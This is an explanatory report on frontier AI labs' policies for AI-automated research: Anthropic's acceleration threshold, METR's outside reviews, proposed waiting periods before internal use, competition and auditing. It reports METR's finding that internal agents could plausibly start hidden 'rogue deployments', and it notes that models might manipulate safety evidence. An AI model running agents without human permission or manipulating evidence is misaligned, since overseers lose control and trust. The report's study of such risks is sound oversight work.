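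Only OpenAI's "Critical" level called for a halt. Google DeepMind's review before large-scale internal use is closer to a checkpoint, because models come to work on their successors through internal use.

Anthropic can still train its next model after crossing its threshold. Its plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself on them.

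Anthropic's policy also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, though Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not. Under this standard, a developer would have to make a strong argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because models might be doing much of the safety analysis by then, the argument should consider whether they had manipulated the evidence.

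### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used one indicator in the private report to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

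METR judged in November that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who had read METR's report on the pace of progress and Anthropic's policy, went further, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, since one estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method alone. When a threshold lies inside that range, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Under the current policy, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if the company determines that it has. Its October 2024 policy instead required an affirmative case that models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. Evidence as uncertain as this year's could hardly have met that standard.

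In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. METR agreed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

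The definition has also kept changing. In April, Anthropic clarified that "doubling" refers to the models' overall progress, not its researchers' productivity. If progress normally made training nine times as effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 81 times as effective, because the ninefold gain would happen twice in that year.

The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which people have used up the easy ideas and progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but AI doubles it again. Although half of all progress would then depend on AI, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall rate would not have changed and the two effects might go on cancelling out. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold, which is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, has been hard to define in practice.

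Better measurements may not settle the matter. In a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

If companies judge for themselves whether they have reached their own thresholds, it matters whether outsiders can check those judgments. METR has done most of the outside checking at Anthropic, on terms that changed several times in 2026.

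For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, published in September, METR drafted the summary and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. For the November studies, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing information.

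Anthropic has since given METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, who publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

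Access inside a company matters because a model can be in use there long before the public hears of it. As Brinsa notes, METR's November study used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which outsiders could not have learned from product launches. But METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

An earlier METR exercise covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A test run only before public release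 would come too late to prevent a rogue deployment during a model's internal use.

### What would the proposed laws require?

Existing rules mostly require disclosure or assessment. Several American states require companies to publish their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that such transparency is no longer sufficient, partly because AI is automating AI research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for risks including loss of control, but doesn't set a waiting period between successive models.

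Amodei's essay is an outline for legislation, not a bill. Besides the waiting period, it proposes that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices. The government could block internal training, internal use or public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

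That last power would turn the waiting period into a checkpoint that a model could fail. Lifland supports it but expects disputes, because there is no settled way to judge such risks. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe, but it also gives developers no extra reason to look for faults.

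A more detailed version of the waiting period appeared on the forum LessWrong 19 days before Amodei's essay. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of each saved model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, so changing even one weight would change it. The developer could then use that saved model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at ten days and could rise to 90.

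The rule applies to a model family as soon as any saved version, even one from the middle of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This avoids some of the uncertainty about when training ends. The developer may keep training those weights during the wait. annawang decided not to block training as well, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and because they would keep discovering better methods during the pause and could apply them all at once afterwards.

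The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a model was already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it. The permission would cover one named model and one incident, and a standards or legislative body would have to confirm or revoke it. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work is much broader.

### Why would a company wait if its rivals don't?

Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day wait before using each new model for research, but it wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival. If it alone waited 60 days, the rival could start using an equally capable model at about the same time, and Anthropic would lose its research advantage. With a 14-day wait, it keeps about 46 days of that lead. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few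 months apart.

Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy because of competition. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

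Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its safety matches theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

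Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever others do. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, and welcomed steps by the White House towards a hotline for reporting incidents, though a hotline would not impose any limits by itself.

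*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) offered an earlier answer to the competition problem. Whenever a model failed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain research and notify other developers, who would pause related work. Each would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Developers would share the burden of stopping, but each would have to trust the others to report their failures and to stop when asked.

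### What could a rival or regulator verify?

It is hard for outsiders to verify that a company observed a waiting period, because they can see when it releases a model but not when its researchers first used it. If the company files a hash of the model's weights with an auditor, the auditor can confirm that those weights existed by the filing date and check later that the company tested the same model it went on to use. But the auditor can't tell from the hash whether anyone used the model before the waiting period ended.

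An auditor checking a ban on using models for capability research that exempts safety work would need records of which model handled each internal request and what the work was for. Anthropic's planned logs of AI development could provide these records if an outsider could access the logs and be sure they were complete. Even complete logs would leave disputes about purpose. For example, a tool that makes training runs easier to monitor might also make them faster, so one project could count as both safety work and capability research.

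Companies are unlikely to show such records to each other. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment to avoid helping its rivals, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A shared auditor could examine each company's records and tell the others only whether that company had kept to the agreed wait. METR's access to internal models at four companies suggests that this is possible, though METR was assessing risk there, not enforcing a rule.

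### Has anyone capped the number of generations?

No laboratory or government appears to have adopted a numerical cap on generations by early December 2026. The company thresholds that mention generations use them to measure speed. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of one generation, and the test was whether a model could bring about a similar improvement in about four weeks. A company could train any number of generations without crossing either threshold, as long as each took long enough.

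The waiting periods come closer to capping generations, since they limit how many links a lineage can gain in a year. The strictest of these proposals, from the AI Futures Project and quoted by annawang, would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months ago to conduct or assist AI research. Under that rule, a lineage could gain at most four links every three years.
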